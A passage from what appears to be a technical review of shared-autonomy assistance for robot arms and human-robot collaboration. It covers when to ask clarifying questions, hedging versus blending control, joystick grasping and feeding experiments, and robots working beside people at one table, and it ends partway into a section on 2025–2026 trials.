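
| Belief in omelette | Cost of a wrong ingredient | Act on best guess | Do nothing | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 10 | −2.8 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.2 |
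| 0.95 | 10 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1.85 | 0 | 0.15 |

A half-minute question is worth asking in every row except the last, where the robot is nearly sure and a mistake is cheap.

Hindsight optimization can't make this calculation. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives the net value of a question as

(average value of the situation after the answer) − (value of the situation now) − (cost of the question).

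The hindsight estimate is an average over the belief, Σ_g b(g) × V_g. An answer will change the belief, but the possible new beliefs, weighted by how likely each answer is, average out to the old one. The expected estimate after asking therefore equals the estimate before asking, which leaves only the penalty for the question. Because the method already assumes that the goal is about to become known, it gives a question no more value than waiting, and it always prefers to wait because waiting has no penalty. If the person has left the kitchen, the robot waits beside the eggs even though no more evidence will come.

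Javdani and colleagues deliberately accept this limitation for joystick control. To gather evidence actively, their robot would have to move its hand to where people with different goals would steer in the most different directions. They cite earlier work suggesting that people get frustrated when a system treats them as an oracle.

Fern and colleagues tested the value of extra planning in games with simulated users. When the assistant looked three steps ahead and took account of how its belief might change, savings in the door game rose from 54% to 62%, but each decision took 2.61 seconds instead of 0.031. In the cooking game, savings rose by at most about one percentage point. The assistant could evidently infer most of what it needed from players' ordinary moves. The assistants in these simulations could not ask questions, so the results don't show how much a direct question would have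 helped.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, an assistant that handles requests in ordinary language. REVOIR lists possible meanings of a request, simulates the person's answer to a question, and asks the question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of interrupting. On a household-planning benchmark, it satisfied 56–59% of preferences, against 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Language models played the users, so the burden of interruption was an assumption.

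Acting at once can be better than asking when the person can correct the assistant. In the egg example, suppose a wrong ingredient takes one minute to remove and the robot then adds the right one. Acting at once saves 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (2 − 1) = 1.6 minutes on average, slightly more than the 1.5 from asking. REVOIR also often favored acting at once in a question-answering test where the simulated user could correct a wrong answer.

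Other systems choose questions by how much they reduce uncertainty about the goal. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a robot that asks whether a dish should be warm or chilled to distinguish oatmeal from a parfait, and that interrupts only if the expected information justifies it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that such a measure does not account for whether the answer will improve the help. For example, asking whether pancakes are for breakfast or dessert might greatly reduce uncertainty, but the assistant should add flour in both cases.

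### Two theorems about how much to help

Farhadi and colleagues offer two theorems about the blending weight in BRACE, which is the share of control given to the robot. In their introductory example, a person reaches for either a large water glass or a small pill bottle, and the bottle calls for more help because it needs a more precise grasp. Suppose the best weight is 0.8 for the bottle and 0.2 for the glass, and the loss is the squared distance from the best weight. If the robot gives the bottle a probability of 0.6, the weight with the lowest expected loss is the probability-weighted average, 0.56, whereas an assistant that commits to the most likely goal uses 0.8.

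Theorem 2 is supposed to show how much the belief-based weight gains over the best-guess weight. The quantity in the printed theorem is

Σ_g b(g) × [U_g(γ_g) − U_g(γ*)],

where U_g is the utility if the goal is g, γ_g is the best weight for that goal and γ* is the best weight under the belief. The best-guess weight is missing from it. The formula compares γ* with the choice of an assistant that knows the goal, so it measures what the belief-based assistant loses by not knowing.

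The proof in Appendix A does compare the right pair. It shows that the belief-based weight is at least as good on average, which follows from the definition of γ* as the weight with the highest average utility. The appendix then gets the size of the gain wrong. Its formula uses the squared gaps between the best-guess weight and each goal's own best weight, which adds up to the best-guess assistant's entire loss against one that knows the goal. Some of that loss falls on the belief-based assistant too. Subtracting it leaves

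gain ≈ ½ × (curvature of the average utility) × (γ* − best-guess weight)²,

with curvature taken as a positive number. The table compares all three quantities for the bottle and the glass.

| Belief in bottle | Printed theorem: belief-based loss | Appendix formula: best-guess loss | Actual gain from using the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.090 | 0.180 | 0.090 |
| 0.60 | 0.086 | 0.144 | 0.058 |
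| 0.95 | 0.017 | 0.018 | 0.001 |

The gain is quadratic, as Farhadi and colleagues claim, but it nearly vanishes once the robot is fairly sure of the goal, even though both published formulas still give a noticeable gain there. According to the paper's introduction, the gain shrinks as uncertainty grows, but according to its appendix, the gain is largest when uncertainty is high. This example agrees with the appendix.

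Theorem 1 is the earlier result that the best weight falls as uncertainty rises, provided that extra help does more for the true goal than for the average goal. Farhadi and colleagues call this condition "Expert Efficiency", but they state it only in the appendix, not with the theorem's three listed assumptions. In the example, the best weight is 0.5 when belief is split evenly between the bottle and the glass. As certainty grows, the best weight rises toward 0.8 if the person wants the bottle, consistent with the theorem, but falls toward 0.2 if they want the glass. The condition fails for the glass because reaching for it takes less help than the average reach.

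Even where the condition holds, the theorem describes only the direction in which help changes, so help can still be strong when the goals are equally likely, as at (0,6) in the two-cup example.

The proof also doesn't account for the robot pushing in the wrong direction. Its average pairs each goal with the robot's best command for that goal, so the robot only has to decide how hard to push. The proof assumes that probability gathers on the true goal as uncertainty falls. But a robot can become certain of the wrong goal, and the theorem doesn't cover how much that robot should help.

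## Joystick experiments with a robot arm

Most of the theoretical guarantees assume that a person behaves the same way whether or not the assistant helps. But people steering a robot arm react to its help. Some ease off the joystick and let the arm work, while others resist it. Javdani and colleagues saw both reactions in a 2015 grasping experiment. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Collaboration* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2018) added a harder task, spearing bites of food with a fork.

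Each participant used every control method in turn, so differences in skill between people mostly cancel out. Both experiments compared expected-cost assistance with blending. The two methods used the same goal-prediction software but differed in what the arm did with the prediction. Blending used Dragan and Srinivasa's distance formula, so the arm gave no help until the hand came within a set distance of an object, whereas expected-cost assistance helped from the start.

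### Picking up one of three objects

A canteen, a block and a glass stood in random order on a table in front of the arm. The participant moved the robot's hand horizontally with the right joystick, raised and lowered it with the left, and closed it with a button. Each trial started with the arm in the same pose and ended when the hand closed.

Ten people took part, nine men and one woman. All had experience in robotics, but none had used this system. They first drove the arm without help, then practised each grasp once with each method, and could ask for more practice. Each person then picked up every object once with each method, for a total of 60 recorded trials. Half started with blending. The researchers called the systems "method1" and "method2" and explained neither, but participants could tell which one they had as soon as a trial began, because only the hedging method helped from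 the starting pose.

With hedging, people finished faster (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (p = 0.021). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equal, and these studies call a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The 2015 paper charts the average times but doesn't give the figures. Javdani's thesis plots sample grasps by two participants, who each took about 14 seconds with blending and 7 to 8 seconds with hedging. Javdani chose those grasps to illustrate how the participants steered, so the typical saving may have been smaller.

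The times cover successful grasps only. People failed four times, twice with each method, by closing the hand too early or knocking the object over. The researchers discarded those trials and had the person try again, so the comparison leaves out the time lost to failures. Javdani and colleagues also note that hedging saved more time on grasps that took longer with blending. This is weak evidence that hedging helps most with difficult grasps, because they plotted the time saved against the blending time itself. A grasp that happened to go slowly with blending would show a large saving even if hedging helped no more with it than with other grasps.

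The researchers had expected people to prefer the faster method. When participants rated from 1 to 7 whether they would like to use each system, blending averaged 4.90 and hedging 4.10. They also rated their preference between the two, from 1 for blending to 7 for hedging, with 4 meaning no preference, and the average was 2.90. Neither difference was significant. A t-test on the published average and spread of the preference score gives a p-value of about 0.08, so ten people were probably too few to determine whether there was a real preference for blending.

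The methods differed most clearly on control, with participants agreeing more strongly that they had felt in control under blending (p = 0.007). They also recognized that hedging let them work faster, and the gap between the methods was smaller on whether the robot had done what they wanted. One participant said that hedging took more practice but then made things a little faster, and still disliked the feeling that it had "a mind of its own". Another complained of unplanned motion. A third disliked hedging at first, came to prefer it slightly, and thought that more experience might strengthen the preference. The study recorded only three grasps per method, so it couldn't test whether more experience would have that effect.

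### Letting the arm work or fighting it

The two participants in the sample grasps steered in opposite ways. The one who preferred hedging relied mostly on the robot's help and pushed the joystick only enough to direct the arm to the right object. Along one axis, the help always moved the arm toward all three objects, so this person never pushed along that axis in the three hedging trials. That movement was shared by all the goals, like moving forward in the two-cup example, and this person had learned to leave it to the robot.

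The participant who preferred blending sometimes pushed against the hedging arm, including along that same axis. Javdani and colleagues also computed the help the arm would have given with a known goal, and this person's pushes opposed that help too. Predicting the goal correctly would therefore not have removed the disagreement, which was probably about the route. The cost function counts only distance to the target, and this person seems to have wanted to approach the object some other way. Even so, the grasp took about 8 seconds with hedging and 14 with blending.

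The goal prediction is based on a model of unaided steering, so pushing back against the assistance can also mislead it. If the arm drifts too far left on its way to the correct object and the person pushes right to straighten it, the software counts that push as evidence for an object on the right.

Javdani's thesis therefore tests an assistant that learns how each person reacts to help. The assistant starts with the model of unaided steering and changes it as little as possible to fit the person's recorded behavior. The changes depend on whether the person resisted help in the last few steps and whether they moved to places that make sense only if help is coming. Before each action, the assistant simulates a few steps ahead so it can avoid help that the model predicts the person will resist and favor help that would let them stop steering.

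Because that simulation was too slow for a real arm, Javdani tested the idea in an on-screen maze with 55 people recruited online. Players moved a robot to a goal hidden from the software, using one control mode for left and right and another for up and down. Switching modes took 0.8 seconds, ten times as long as crossing an ordinary square. The assistant could help only by switching modes for the player.

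The average cost of a maze was 35.7 without help, 18.8 with the original prediction model and 18.1 with the one that learned people's reactions. The player and the assistant sometimes switched modes at the same moment, which undid the change. The learning version reduced the study's measure of these clashes by about two-fifths, from 0.057 to 0.033 (p = 0.015), but reduced the cost by only about 4%. Players rated their control significantly lower with the learning version than without help (p = 0.005), and no other pair of methods differed significantly on that question.

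### Spearing a bite of food

The feeding study used the Kinova Mico, a commercial assistive arm. Javdani chose eating because earlier research had identified it as one of the most important tasks for such arms, yet owners told interviewers that they generally don't attempt it because it takes too much effort. The Mico's joystick controls two directions of movement at a time, so the user presses a button to switch between three control modes that together cover all six.

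In each trial, the arm first moved to a pose from which a camera on its wrist could locate three bites of food on a plate. The participant said aloud which bite they wanted, so that the researchers could judge success. They then steered the fork until it was directly above that bite, and the researchers measured only this steering. When the participant held down the button, the arm moved straight down, speared the bite and served it.

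Participants used the arm without help, with blending, with hedging, and with full autonomy, in which the software chose a bite and moved the fork to it. Each person did five trials with each of the four methods, in an order that varied between people. Before the trials, they practiced for five minutes without help. The researchers told them that the robot might help or take over completely, but did not explain the methods.

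The 23 participants were able-bodied people from the local community, 11 men and 12 women aged 19 to 59. One did not understand the instructions, so the analysis covers 22. Another participant's blending trials and final ranking are missing because a finger of the robot had broken. Two others are missing one trial each.

The table compares hedging with the other three methods, and blending with steering alone. The p-values in brackets are corrected for the number of comparisons, and a dash means no significant difference.

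| Measure | Hedging against blending | Hedging against steering alone | Hedging against full autonomy | Blending against steering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speared the intended bite | More often (0.050) | More often (0.021) | – | – |
| Time | Shorter (<0.001) | Shorter (<0.001) | Longer (0.001) | – |
| Mode switches | Fewer (<0.001) | Fewer (<0.001) | – | – |
| Joystick input | Less (<0.001) | Less (<0.001) | More (<0.001) | Less (0.026) |
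| Felt in control | Less (<0.001) | Less (0.008) | More (<0.001) | Less (0.002) |
| Felt able to work quickly | More (0.010) | More (0.043) | – | – |
| Would like to use it | More (0.012) | – | – | – |
| Final ranking | Higher (0.006) | – | – | – |

The success result against blending is only just significant, with an unrounded p-value of 0.0498. For joystick input in the last column, the thesis reports p-values of 0.026 in its text and 0.004 in its summary table, both significant.

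Hedging removed most of the mode switching. Eight of the 22 participants never changed modes in their five hedging trials, and the average amount of switching was not significantly different from that under full autonomy, where nobody could switch. Mode switching is tedious and slow, and Javdani cites an earlier finding that it takes up about 17% of the time people spend steering an arm this way.

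Blending did no better than unaided steering on success, time or mode switches. It also had the worst average liking and ranking of the four methods, though only hedging was significantly better. Hedging did not significantly beat unaided steering on either measure. Javdani writes in the concluding chapter that users preferred hedging to both blending and direct control, but only the preference over blending was significant.

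### Why blending helped so late

In the feeding trials, blending gave no help for 69% of the time because its confidence was too low. It first helped after 29.4 seconds on average, while a whole trial with hedging averaged 18.5 seconds. If the 29.4 seconds were 69% of a typical blending trial, that trial lasted about 43 seconds, though this is a rough estimate because the two averages may not match exactly.

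The delay occurred because users first had to turn the fork downward so it could spear food, which took several mode switches. Turning the fork does not bring it closer to the plate, so it did not raise the blending method's distance-based confidence, and the arm gave no help during the hardest part of the task. By the time the fork was close enough for blending to start, the user only had to line it up with a bite.

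All three bites require the fork to point down, so people turn it in much the same way whichever bite they want. The turning therefore leaves the assistant's belief at about one third for each bite. An assistant that waits until one goal stands out will wait throughout the turning, however good its prediction or its measure of confidence.

The hedging method could help right away because turning the fork was useful for all three bites. Many participants gave little input while the arm turned the fork and brought it near the plate, and then steered toward the bite they wanted. The ratio of the robot's help to the person's input was therefore highest early in the trial and fell toward the end. Blending gave no help at the start. One participant said of blending that "most of the hard work was done by me", and one comment on hedging was that "having help earlier with fork orientation was best".

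### Pulled back to the wrong spot

The hedging method had its own problem in the last few centimetres. The camera's estimate of a bite's position was sometimes slightly off, and when a participant moved the fork from the estimated spot to the real bite, the arm kept pulling it back.

The arm's pull weakens as the fork nears the estimated position of the bite, and reaches zero only there. If the pull starts to fade 4 cm away and the estimate is off by 1 cm, the arm still pulls at a quarter of its full strength when the fork is directly over the bite. The person has to push back just as hard to keep it there, and if they let go of the joystick, the fork slides to the wrong spot.

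Better goal prediction would make this worse. If the software gives the correct bite a probability of 1, all of its pull is toward the misjudged spot. Hedging over goals doesn't protect against position errors, because the belief covers which bite the person wants, not where it is. Blending with the distance formula has the same weakness, since confidence rises as the fork approaches the bite's estimated position.

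Hedging had a slightly higher average success rate than full autonomy, though the difference was not significant. Javdani attributes it to participants who still managed to make fine adjustments for small errors in vision and movement. Full autonomy allowed no such adjustments, and eight people had at least one failed trial under it. Javdani suggests that the robot should detect when someone is making these adjustments and reduce its help.

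### Why people liked hedging in one task and leaned against it in the other

In both experiments people were faster with hedging but felt less in control. In the grasping study they tended to prefer blending despite hedging's speed, but in the feeding study they significantly preferred hedging to blending.

Javdani mainly explains the results by when the difficult part of each task came. Grasping the canteen, block or glass took little rotation, and the joysticks did not control rotation at all. Participants using blending could easily move the hand close to the object, and the software was then confident enough to turn the hand for them. In the feeding task, the rotation came first, and blending did not help with it. Javdani believes people were more willing to give up control when doing so spared them the mode switches and the turning, which felt more tedious than moving the fork across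 the plate.

Javdani also points out that much of the help in the feeding task came in directions the joystick was not controlling at the time. This help may have been popular because it was more useful, or because people mind less when the robot moves in a direction they are not steering. The grasping study fits the second explanation. Participants there could steer all three directions of hand travel at any time, so whenever the arm moved the hand in a way they hadn't intended, it did so in a direction they were controlling. Javdani did not test the two explanations separately.

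The feeding task was also harder, and some earlier studies found that people want more help with harder tasks. Javdani doubts that difficulty and speed explain the whole change, because much else differed. The grasping group was small and trained in robotics, while the feeding group was larger and came from the general public. The groups also used different joysticks. The timing explanation is plausible, but it rests on only two tasks, and no experiment has varied timing alone.

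The loss of control may have little to do with hedging. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) tested blending with a robot that had already been given the target object, so it had no goal to predict. Twenty-four people used a joystick to steer an arm toward a can, with the robot's share of control set at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The joystick always set the speed, and the arm stopped whenever the person did. Even so, the larger the robot's share, the less people agreed with statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm".

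Performance, however, improved when the robot had more control. Paths were shorter, and the people who felt most in control tended to take longer ones (a correlation of 0.52). In the grasping study, hedging gave more help than blending, and for longer, so it could lower the control rating even if it never pulled toward the wrong object. Collier and colleagues found some trials with a nearly optimal path and a neutral or better control rating, so the trade-off does not always hold.

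Collier and colleagues then gave the same people a dial for the robot's share of control. The average setting was at or near one half in about 54% of the 192 trials and near full autonomy in 20%, and in 5% people took no help. The dial started each trial at one half, and in two-thirds of trials people didn't touch it during the reach. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that the starting position may have influenced the choices, and they suspect that using the dial while steering took too much attention. The results are better evidence that preferences vary widely than of which amount of help is most popular.

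One recent trial suggests that people can feel in control while a robot helps them toward several goals. In their 2026 item-picking task, Genua and colleagues reduced joystick input by at least 60% and path length by at least 44% compared with two distance-based controllers. Participants still reported high control, high predictability and low workload.

Their controller follows the person's command more closely when the belief is spread across many goals, which could explain the good ratings. The setup may also have helped. The gamepad's two sticks covered all three directions of movement, so nobody had to switch modes, and participants practised with each controller until they felt comfortable. In the feeding study, participants had practised only without help.

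People also blame different things for failures, which affects their ratings. In the feeding study, 19 participants failed at least once while steering alone, but only two commented on their own performance. Others said the system "seemed off for some reason", or blamed the joystick or their viewpoint. Of the eight who saw full autonomy fail, five criticized the algorithm. When the person and the robot shared control, participants did not blame the software for failures such as a badly aligned fork. People may therefore rate shared control more highly than its errors warrant, but this would raise ratings for blending as much as for hedging, so it can't explain why people preferred hedging.

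### Starting early or averaging over goals

Unlike blending, hedging averaged over the goals, and it also started helping earlier. These experiments can't show how much of the gain came from each difference. Separating them would have required an assistant that acts on its best guess from the start, with no threshold, and neither study included one.

Such an assistant might have done well in the feeding task. Even if it picked one of the three bites at random, and so was wrong two times in three, it would still turn the fork downward and bring it to the plate, which all three bites require. After a wrong guess, the person would have to move the fork across to the right bite against the assistant's pull toward the wrong one, though that pull would fade as their steering changed the assistant's belief. The time and effort of this correction may be small compared with the 29 seconds in which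 blending gave no help. The feeding result is therefore strong evidence against waiting for confidence, but much weaker evidence that averaging over goals beats an early guess.

Averaging should matter more when a wrong guess sends the arm somewhere that is hard to leave. The grasping task comes closer to this, since the three objects stood apart on a table and each needed its own hand position. But blending's main fault in both studies was that it acted too late, and neither study reports how often it pulled toward the wrong object, so they provide little evidence about committing too early.

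Full autonomy is the only design in either study that committed to one goal from the beginning. It was the fastest of the four feeding methods and required the least joystick input, but it chose the bite without regard to what the participant wanted. One person said it was the fastest and easiest but ignored the marshmallow they wanted, and another said it "made me feel inadequate". On average, people ranked steering the arm without help above full autonomy, but the difference was not significant. This shows the drawback of ignoring the person's choice altogether, which is more extreme than guessing it early and correcting the guess.

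Both experiments also used the same hand-written cost function based on distance. Javdani and colleagues describe it as a baseline and expect that changes such as accounting for collisions would improve it. It does not represent what the person who resisted the arm in the grasping study seemed to want, or the small position errors in the feeding study. This cost function, rather than hedging, may therefore have caused some of the complaints about hedging. An assistant could keep the same averaging rule and learn each user's preferred route, which the 2015 paper proposes as a next step.

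### Who took part

Javdani and colleagues analysed data from 32 people in these two experiments, none of whom were recruited as people who need an assistive arm. The grasping group had experience in robotics, and the feeding group was able-bodied. Newer studies still rely heavily on similar groups. Genua and colleagues' 20 participants had an average age of 22. *SAPS* (2026), which combines joystick input with a pretrained robot-control model, used 14 able-bodied people in its main test but also included a case study in one user's home.

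Collier and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to disabled users, who may experience control over a device differently. Javdani mentions a hypothesis that disabled people see an assistive arm as an extension of themselves, which could make unwanted movement more objectionable. But someone who finds a joystick tiring may value the saved effort more than a volunteer who uses it for an hour.

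Collier and colleagues cite little direct evidence, but what they cite favors control. Dae-Jin Kim and colleagues had people with spinal cord injuries use an arm for three weeks, either manually or with full autonomy. Full autonomy took significantly less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control. Tapomayukh Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in a 2020 study of robot-assisted feeding that people with mobility impairments also tended to prefer options that required more effort and left them more control. Neither study compared hedging with blending, so it is still unknown whether people who depend on such an arm would give up control to hedging in exchange for a quicker meal, as the able-bodied participants in the other feeding study did.

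## Experiments with people and robots at one table

In the joystick studies, the arm had to reach the object the person wanted. When a person and a robot do separate jobs side by side, the robot usually has to pick a different object, and a wrong guess about the person's goal can put its hand in the person's way. *Bayesian Intention for Enhanced Human Robot Collaboration* (2024) shows an arm avoiding the object the person wants while it fetches the ingredients for a bowl of cereal. If the person reaches for the milk while the arm is heading for it, the arm goes for the banana instead.

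*Human-Robot Shared Workspace Collaboration via Hindsight Optimization* (Pellegrinelli, Admoni and colleagues, 2016) adapted the hedging method to people and robots working at one table and tested it against a robot that commits to one prediction. Javdani and colleagues included the experiment in their 2018 article, along with the feeding study.

### Choosing a box the person doesn't want

In the experiment, the person and the robot each had a job to do on the same four boxes, and they couldn't easily work on one box at the same time. For each box h that the person might be reaching for, the software finds the cheapest box the robot could work on instead:

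V(x, h) = min of V_r(x) over all boxes r that don't clash with h.

Here V_r(x) is the cost-to-go from the robot's position x to box r. The robot then averages these costs over its belief about h, as in the two-cup example.

A rough guess is more useful here than it is with a joystick. Suppose a robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to one of four boxes and splits the rest evenly among the other three. An arm that has to reach the person's box will pick the wrong one half the time, but a robot that only has to avoid that box can take one of the other three and will clash with the person one time in six. This advantage disappears as the boxes run out, and with only two left, a robot with a belief of 0.5 will clash with the person half the time.

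However, a cost function based only on distance doesn't account for the fact that a clash can do more harm than a detour. Suppose box A is to the left of the robot's hand, box B is slightly farther away on the right, and box C is farther still. The robot assigns a probability of 0.4 to the person wanting A, and 0.3 each to B and C. If the person wants A, the robot's nearest free box is B. If the person wants B or C, it is A. The pull toward A therefore has a weight of 0.6, and the hand drifts toward the box the person most probably wants. It turns back only when the probability of A passes one half, so the robot stays out of the way only if it updates its belief quickly enough as the person reaches.

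Pellegrinelli and colleagues also had a new reason for using hindsight optimization, which never acts to gather information. They assumed that people move the same way whatever the robot does, so the robot cannot act to get more evidence about their goals. That assumption is doubtful at a shared table, where people sometimes wait for the robot to finish. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) starts from the opposite assumption. Its robot steers the work toward points where people with different goals would do different things next. *I've Changed My Mind*, by several of the same researchers, describes a simple way to do this in a kitchen. No step can be repeated, so if the robot does the steps that many recipes share, the person is left with the ones that reveal the dish. Helping with shared steps can therefore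 also speed up goal inference.

### Stamping boxes while someone ties bows

Four boxes stood in a row between the participant and HERB, a two-armed robot, with a ribbon under each box. The participant tied a bow around every box while the robot stamped the tops with a marker, and each could work in any order. The researchers didn't tell participants to avoid the robot, but its hand got in the way of anyone tying a bow on the box it was stamping.

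Each of the 28 participants did the task once with each of three versions of the robot, in varying order. The fixed robot stamped the boxes in a random order and ignored the person. The committing robot waited until its confidence in the person's box reached 50%, chose a different box, and stopped tracking the person's goal until it had finished stamping. The hedging robot acted on its whole belief about the person's goal and kept adjusting its movement as that belief changed.

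Pellegrinelli and colleagues dropped two participants who hadn't followed instructions, which left 26. They also lost the distance measurements for five others because the camera mistracked them. A dash in the table marks an average they show only in a chart, and the overall ratings combine their separate averages for trials with and without a collision.

| Measure | Fixed | Committing | Hedging |
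|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with a collision, out of 26 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Share of time in collision | – | 0.44% | 0% |
| Time for the robot to finish | 46.4 s | 56.7 s | 64.6 s |
| Time for both to finish | 58.6 s | 60.6 s | 65.9 s |
| Person's idle time | 1.62 s | – | 0.46 s |
| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.3 |

A collision here means that the robot's hand came within 8 cm of the person's, so the two did not necessarily touch. The hedging robot spent significantly less time in collision than the committing one (p = 0.033), though the difference was only 0.44% of a one-minute trial, or about a quarter of a second. More strikingly, eight people had a collision with the committing robot and none did with the hedging robot, and a sign test on that split gives p = 0.008. The committing robot did not do clearly better than the fixed one, which collided in 12 trials. Predicting the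 person's goal seems to have given little protection once the robot stopped checking the prediction.

The hedging robot was the slowest of the three. Participants' working time did not differ significantly between the versions, so the robot caused most of the delay. With the fixed robot, the pair finished on average about 12 seconds after the robot did, because the person was still tying bows, compared with about one second with the hedging robot.

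Pellegrinelli and colleagues report that the 5.3-second gap in total time between committing and hedging was not significant, though the p-value calculated from their published statistics is about 0.03 before correcting for three comparisons and about 0.10 after. They also call the fixed robot's two-second lead over the committing robot significant, but their published averages and spreads don't support that.

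Idle time is the time a person's hands were still while the robot was working. People idled significantly less with the hedging robot than with the fixed one, by a little over a second per trial. The abstracts of the 2016 paper and the 2018 article list less idling as an advantage of hedging over predict-then-act, but the 2016 results show a significant difference only between the hedging and fixed robots.

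After each trial, participants answered four questions about safety and four about how well they had worked together. Ratings were lower when a collision had occurred (p = 0.018), but otherwise did not differ significantly by method (p = 0.733). Among trials without a collision, the fixed robot had the highest average, 5.6, against 5.4 for the committing robot and 5.3 for the hedging one. Pellegrinelli and colleagues argue that the ratings still support hedging, because collisions lower ratings and the hedging robot had none. Over all trials, though, the hedging robot's average was less than a tenth of a point above the committing robot's.

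### Averaging over goals or continuing to watch

The two robots differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hedging. The hedging robot averaged over the person's possible goals, could start moving before it was confident, and kept watching after it had started. It also chose its movement step by step, while the fixed and committing robots used CHOMP, a motion planner that computes a whole path before the arm moves.

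The choice of planner matters most for the task times. Pellegrinelli and colleagues say the hedging robot was slow because constant replanning slowed its arm. A faster controller might remove that delay without changing the averaging rule, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether hedging itself is slow.

The lack of collisions was probably due more to the robot's continual monitoring than to averaging over goals, and Pellegrinelli and colleagues also attribute it to monitoring. In the example with boxes A, B and C, averaging alone sent the robot's hand toward the box the person was most likely to choose, and the hand turned back only when the robot updated its belief about the person's goal.

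It would have been useful to test a fourth robot that acted on its best guess and checked that guess before every movement. In the example, it would have avoided A from the start and gone to B, with a 0.3 chance of a clash instead of 0.4. But if A and B were almost equally likely and the more likely one kept changing, this robot would keep changing direction, while a hedging robot's movement would change only gradually.

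Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, address the same weakness differently. Their drone shares a set of tasks with a person, some of which need both of them at once. It continuously updates its belief about the person's target from their position and direction of movement, but changes its own target only when its confidence passes a threshold and it isn't already close to its current target. This best-guess design cut the time for cooperative work by 25.4% compared with the baselines, although it predicted the person's target correctly only about 74% of the time.

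### Replanning on a single best guess

The missing robot appears in another experiment, but that experiment had no hedging robot to compare it with. In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2016), Liu, Hamrick and colleagues had people work with virtual robots on a screen. Each layout had five or six tasks. Either partner could do some of them alone, but others needed both partners, and whoever arrived first at one of those had to wait. The participant clicked on a task, and their avatar travelled there along a curved path.

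The fixed robot planned the whole job at the start and changed the plan only if it became unworkable. The reactive robot replanned each time the person reached a task. The predictive robot identified the person's most probable target while the person was still moving, assumed that prediction was right, and computed the best division of the remaining work without planning for the other possible targets. It repeated this as the person moved.

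Liu and colleagues analyzed data from 196 people recruited online, each of whom did 15 layouts with each robot. For half of the participants, the predictive robot had to infer the target from the avatar's movement. For the other half, it received the true target as soon as the person clicked.

| Predictive robot | Time saved per layout against the reactive robot | Rating above the reactive robot, on a 7-point scale | Person and robot went for the same single-person task |
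|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred the target | 0.47 s | 0.91 | 8.6% |
| Received the target | 0.69 s | 1.44 | 1.5% |

The reactive robot went for the same single-person task as the person 14.6% of the time, and the fixed robot did so 18.1% of the time.

The inferring robot's belief was wrong in about 27% of time steps, and in up to 41% in some layouts, but it still saved roughly two-thirds as much time as a robot with perfect knowledge. Constant replanning is a likely reason. A robot that starts toward the wrong task and soon turns around loses little time, as long as it hasn't finished something it can't undo.

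The results show that a robot can do well by acting on its best guess, without averaging across goals, if it keeps checking that guess. They don't show whether averaging would have helped, because no robot in the study averaged. The task was also forgiving, since two avatars heading for the same circle wasted effort but nobody risked a collision with a metal arm. Liu and colleagues picked layouts in which simulations had predicted that the reactive and predictive robots would perform differently, so the gaps might be smaller in ordinary layouts.

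People clearly noticed the difference between these robots, and their preference for the predictive one grew over the session. In the gift-wrapping study the ratings hardly changed, perhaps because the study had far fewer participants, who spent only one trial with each robot, or because people judge a large robot working within reach on other things.

### Reaching early for what the person will ask for

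A robot can also predict which object its partner will need next and fetch it early. *Cost-Based Anticipatory Action Selection for Human–Robot Fluency* (Hoffman and Breazeal, 2007) proposed choosing such early actions by how likely they were to be right and how risky they were. *Anticipatory Robot Control for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (Huang and Mutlu, 2016) tested a version of the idea on a real robot arm. The robot played a café worker, and participants ordered smoothies by naming five fruits, one at a time, from a menu of 12. Eye-tracking glasses recorded which fruits they looked at, and software used this to guess which fruit they would name next.

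The robot planned a movement when its confidence passed 0.36 and began to move at 0.43. It moved only part of the way, going farther when it was more confident. Huang and Mutlu had it wait to grasp a fruit until the participant named it, so that it could recover easily from a wrong guess.

Among the 24 people analyzed, the arm took an average of 6.3 seconds to grasp the fruit after the request, against 8.8 seconds for a version that waited for the request before moving. The software guessed the right fruit only 56% of the time. The grasp took 5.4 seconds after a right guess and 7.4 seconds after a wrong one, still faster than waiting. About half of the wrong guesses were for a fruit next to the right one, so the arm had already covered most of the distance. The remaining failures, including eight cases with no guess, took 8.1 seconds.

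So the arm benefited from movement shared between goals without calculating it, much as an early wrong guess might have turned the fork downward in the feeding study. Huang and Mutlu suggest doing this on purpose, by having an unsure robot move to a spot from which it can easily change its plan. Being one box off in the café brings the arm closer to the right fruit, but in gift-wrapping the same error can bring the robot's hand and the person's together while the person ties a bow.

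Participants rated the anticipating robot as more aware of their choices, 5.1 against 3.9 on a seven-point scale. Eight said they preferred it because it was efficient or proactive. Two preferred the waiting robot. One found it "freaky" that the anticipating robot's arm followed their gaze, and the other had seen the arm start moving in the opposite direction from the fruit they wanted.

### Trials from 2025 and 2026

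Recent trials have mostly compared prediction with reaction. In *Proactive Motion Planning for Human-Robot Cooperation* (Basei, Lamon and colleagues, 2026), ten people built with blocks while a robot arm carried objects from a conveyor to four drop stations in the same area. Both versions of the robot tracked the person continuously. One avoided only the person's current position, and the other also avoided the positions a neural network predicted for the next second.

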